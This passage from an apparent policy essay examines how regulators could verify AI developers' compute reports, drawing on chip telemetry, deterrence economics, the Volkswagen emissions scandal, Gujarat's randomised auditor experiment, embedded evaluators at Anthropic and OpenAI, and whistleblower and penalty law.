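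Classifying what chips are doing has progressed further. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, such as temperature, clock speed, power and memory use, sampled once a second. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy when the operator did not try to disguise the training. But these readings come from software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. Other researchers are studying the electromagnetic signals that chips give off, which an external sensor can pick up. An operator would have to change the computation to alter those signals.

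This kind of classifier identifies the type of work but not the amount, which a regulator would still have to estimate. The classifier could flag a building where the operator has declared that the chips only serve customer requests but they behave as if they were training a model.

Forecasts of when the whole system might be ready depend on the threats it must withstand. Scher and Thiergart thought that operators could keep detailed registers of their work within a year, but that re-running samples would become possible in one to five years. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that the operator might be a hostile state, that training could be spread over many small sites and that the work might involve military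 secrets. A national regulator inspecting a commercial company could probably start sooner with a simpler version, because it can send people to read the code.

### Cost, secrecy and security

The most precise version of these checks might need a sensor on every chip, and analysts estimated that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but would have a larger margin of error. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip checks to suit rules that can tolerate such margins, so the choice between the two depends largely on the threshold. In the example above, a regulator concerned only with runs of 10^26 FLOP could accept cruder equipment than one concerned with runs of 10^25 FLOP. Storing the records is cheap by comparison. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data from customer requests would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost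 of processing those requests.

Secrecy is probably the harder objection. To re-run a job, the regulator needs the code, the data and the model, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. One proposed answer is a small data centre that both sides guard. The regulator supplies and secures the computers, so it can rely on the results. The company controls the outer building and everything that leaves it, so it can let out only a short answer, such as whether a segment matched. Harack and colleagues also rely on such a shared centre, but nobody has yet shown that one can satisfy two parties who deeply distrust each other.

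A domestic regulator has less need for such an elaborate arrangement, because tax inspectors and drug regulators already handle trade secrets under confidentiality laws. The company's secrets could still be stolen from the regulator, particularly by foreign spies. Doing the work on the company's premises and taking no copies away would reduce that risk.

New equipment can also create new security problems. A device that reads the traffic between chips could be used to steal a model or sabotage a training run, and if the traffic is encrypted, the regulator can't read it without the key. Baker and colleagues propose using simple, published designs that both sides examine, taking random samples apart, and keeping the devices off the internet. Power sensors reveal less and are easier to inspect, so they are a more acceptable place to start. Even these need some physical supervision, because an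 operator could run a hidden cable around a sensor or power some of its chips from an unmetered generator.

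## Auditors, insiders and penalties

Re-running jobs, counting chips and reading electricity meters all raise the chance that a regulator will catch a false report. Auditors and employees can raise it too, since auditors inside a company can see records that a regulator can't, and some employees may already know that a figure is false. How high the chance needs to be depends on what the company would gain from a false report and what it would lose if caught.

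### When misreporting pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will misreport if:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a false compute report is worth $3 billion to a company, perhaps because it lets the company train a prohibited model, and the penalty is $30 billion. Misreporting pays if the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. If the company also had to hand back the gain, that threshold would fall to about 9 per cent (3 ÷ 33). If the penalty were only $2 billion and the company kept the gain, misreporting would pay even if the regulator caught every offender.

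If three independent checks each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a false report, the chance that at least one finds it is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). In a self-operated fleet, however, the checks are rarely independent, because the same company supplies the firmware, the job records and the staff who answer questions about both.

The model treats a company as one person who pays at once. In practice, a penalty may arrive many years after the gain. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $30 billion in nine years' time is worth about $12.7 billion today, which raises the necessary chance of detection from 10 to 24 per cent. An executive who expects to have left by then may ignore the penalty altogether, since the shareholders will pay it. The threat of prison is different because nobody else can serve the sentence. The formula also omits damage to reputation, through which a company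 can lose customers and staff whatever the court decides.

### What Volkswagen paid

By 2026 the emissions scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion. How much the company gained is harder to establish. Bernard and colleagues estimated that inferior emission controls could save hundreds of dollars per car, and a saving of $300 on each of 11 million cars would come to $3.3 billion. On those rough figures, the scheme could be expected to lose money if the chance of detection was above about 10%.

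Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. The range for the criminal fine under the sentencing guidelines was $17 billion to $34 billion. In 2018 German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion. Only €5 million of that was punishment, the most German law allowed, and the rest was meant to take away the company's profit from the offence.

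Most of the €32 billion Volkswagen lost went on costs other than fines, such as buying back and repairing cars, compensating owners and paying lawyers. A false compute report would leave no comparable group of customers who could demand their money back, so a legislator who wanted to threaten a chip operator with as large a loss would have to put nearly all of it into the fine.

Volkswagen's reputation suffered limited damage. The company's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, yet in 2016 the group sold more vehicles than any other carmaker.

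Several people also went to prison. In 2017 American judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence in Germany in 2023 after confessing. In May 2025, almost ten years after the company's admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, denies wrongdoing. His trial began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

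### Why the threat of punishment failed

When work on the American engine began in 2006, nobody at Volkswagen could have expected the €32 billion, or about €2,900 per car, that the company eventually paid. General Motors had paid about $96 per car over its Cadillacs, and the truck makers' settlement came to about $770 per engine. If Volkswagen's managers had the Cadillac case in mind, they would have expected a penalty smaller than the saving, and the scheme would have looked profitable even if detection were certain. By 2015 the Clean Air Act allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the cars in the EPA's notice, but no carmaker had ever paid anything close to that.

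Managers also had reason to think detection was unlikely, because the official tests ran cars on rollers through published speed profiles. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted with its plea, engineers realised they could not meet the new American limits within their budget and schedule. Some objected to the defeat device in 2006, but a senior manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. That manager was weighing the immediate failure of a project against an uncertain loss that would fall on the whole company years later.

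Once the cars were on sale, the manufacturer couldn't stop cheating without explaining why. Each year of sales raised the cost of confessing, so a heavy penalty can discourage disclosure as well as fraud. Regulators often address this by greatly reducing penalties for voluntary disclosure. A chip operator that finds a wrong conversion factor should likewise face a small penalty at most for correcting its past reports, provided it does so before the regulator asks. The reduction can't be too generous, or a company could misreport and then confess whenever an inspection looked imminent.

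### The employee who told the regulator

In August 2015 California's regulator was still refusing to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models, and managers prepared their staff for a meeting with its officials. On 19 August an employee ignored the managers' instructions and told the officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted this two weeks later.

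Outsiders started the investigation, and the employee helped to conclude it nine years after the first objections inside the company and 15 months after the West Virginia team delivered its report. A regulator that relied on an insider to expose a false meter might have to wait as long.

Evidence may be destroyed before the regulator obtains it. According to the statement of facts, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents after a company lawyer suggested that an order to preserve them was coming. A chip operator's engineering logs would be just as easy to delete. The operator could deposit signed hashes of its logs with the regulator each week, which would reveal later changes to the logs without disclosing their contents. To protect against deletion, someone outside the company would need to hold full copies.

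Employees who report wrongdoing often lose their careers for a benefit that goes to the public. US law on vehicle safety offsets this by paying informants between 10 and 30 per cent of large penalties, and in 2021 the safety regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. A similar reward would be worth a lot to somebody who wrote a meter's firmware, though it could also attract weak or malicious claims that take up a regulator's time.

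### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Auditors could discover that a report is false before an employee disclosed it, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

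In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report a two-year test of an alternative, which they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before.

The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team then repeated measurements at the same chimneys in a random sample of the plants. The auditors knew about these back-checks but could not predict where they would happen. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks also earned more.

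Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. A developer would also want its compute total to fall just below a limit.

The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

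The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change relative to how widely their emissions varied. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In Becker's terms, the experiment raised the chance of detection without changing the penalty, and the emissions limits also stayed the same.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

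### From hundreds of plants to a handful of AI companies

The conflict of interest is the same in any industry, and central payment is easy to adapt to AI. A regulator could charge every large developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. A second team can also do back-checks by re-running segments of a training job that the first team has already checked.

Compute totals suit this system better than most of what AI evaluators now study. Two honest experts who re-run the same segment on the same chips should get nearly the same number of operations. But they may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a back-check would not show which of them was careless.

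Random assignment is harder when there are perhaps half a dozen developers and few organisations with the skills to audit them. The draw might pick an auditor that had just finished consulting for the same company, or one whose staff had no experience with TPUs. An AI auditor that offended one of six developers would also lose a sixth of its market, a greater loss than in Gujarat, where an auditor had hundreds of other plants to work for. The regulator could still appoint the auditors, rotate them every few years and forbid companies to dismiss them. Even with little randomness, this would keep the most important feature of the experiment, that the company cannot choose its auditor.

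An auditor in Gujarat could also measure a chimney's emissions in a day with ordinary equipment. Checking a training run would take months of access and extensive help from the company's engineers, and auditors who depend on that help may hesitate to annoy them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage fits them.

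In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

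The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in its public report but admitted in the private version that it might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A developer could report a compute total just under a threshold with the same confidence, and only a reader of the private version would know how uncertain it was.

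Careful reviewers also catch small errors. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found that the evidence presented did not adequately support the report's conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. By contrast, under the rules for power plants, missing data usually counts against the plant.

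Some evidence, such as a company's own answers, is much harder to check. For its first review of this kind, METR (2025) received unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and verbally. Reviewers who rely on a company's answers have to assume good faith on many points, and a developer trying to mislead them could exploit that.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions of non-public information, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models used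 only internally. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

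If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list therefore could not use that route to report a false meter discreetly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

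Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw, which an attacker could use. In a compute audit, the same delay would give a dishonest company time to alter its records, so the auditors would need to copy them first.

### Who pays, and what the evaluators examine

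Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This arrangement is close to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic argues that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist for this purpose, and has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026.

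Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR relies on donations. Neither would lose a fee by publishing bad news, though both could lose access.

None of the published assessment plans includes an audit of training compute or chip firmware. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not chip-hour records or the firmware of its Jalapeño chips. METR's staff might well come across compute records at Anthropic, but the company cites compute information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's staff would not find TPU or Trainium firmware there, because Google and Amazon design those chips.

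Neither programme covers Google, the clearest example of a company that operates its own fleet. Google hired NCC Group to review its private AI service, but NCC Group examined the TPU platform only in outline.

The evaluators' experience would still be useful to a compute auditor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically rather than wait for new model releases. Compute audits would need a similar schedule, since a company may release a model months after training it, or never.

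### What employees may report

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. An engineer who writes chip firmware or schedules jobs in a data centre would probably fall outside the law's definition of a protected employee. California's general labour law would still protect an employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation, but reporting an undercount that breaks no rule might not qualify.

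New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

The EU's protection is wider, because its whistleblower directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities, and an employer that dismisses them has to prove that it did so for a reason other than their report. The European Commission's AI Office also has an anonymous reporting channel. The directive may not help a firmware engineer employed in California much, because a European court has little power over a dismissal there.

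### Penalties for a false figure

The maximum fines differ enormously:

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 25% for a company with a turnover of $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's in 2025 |

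The comparison makes the two states' fines look weaker than they are, because a company that undercounts today saves far less than $3 billion. If the saving were $500,000, California's maximum fine would deter a company that faced a 50 per cent chance of detection. The fines would become inadequate if legislators attached more valuable permissions to the same thresholds.

The state laws also might not treat a false compute total as a false statement. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not require developers to file a compute total. A company that used a false total to avoid publishing its safety framework would more clearly violate the duty to publish than the ban on false statements. New York's ban on materially false or misleading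 statements also centres on safety documents.

The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Because the rule covers negligence, a company has a reason to check its answers for errors that favour it, which it would not have if the rule covered only deliberate lies.

All three laws fine the company. The American acid rain programme also requires each power plant to name a representative, who certifies every emissions report and can personally face a fine or prison for a knowingly false one. A compute law could require the same of a named executive at each chip operator. The executive would then have a personal reason to ask the engineers how the meter counts, and to get the answer in writing.
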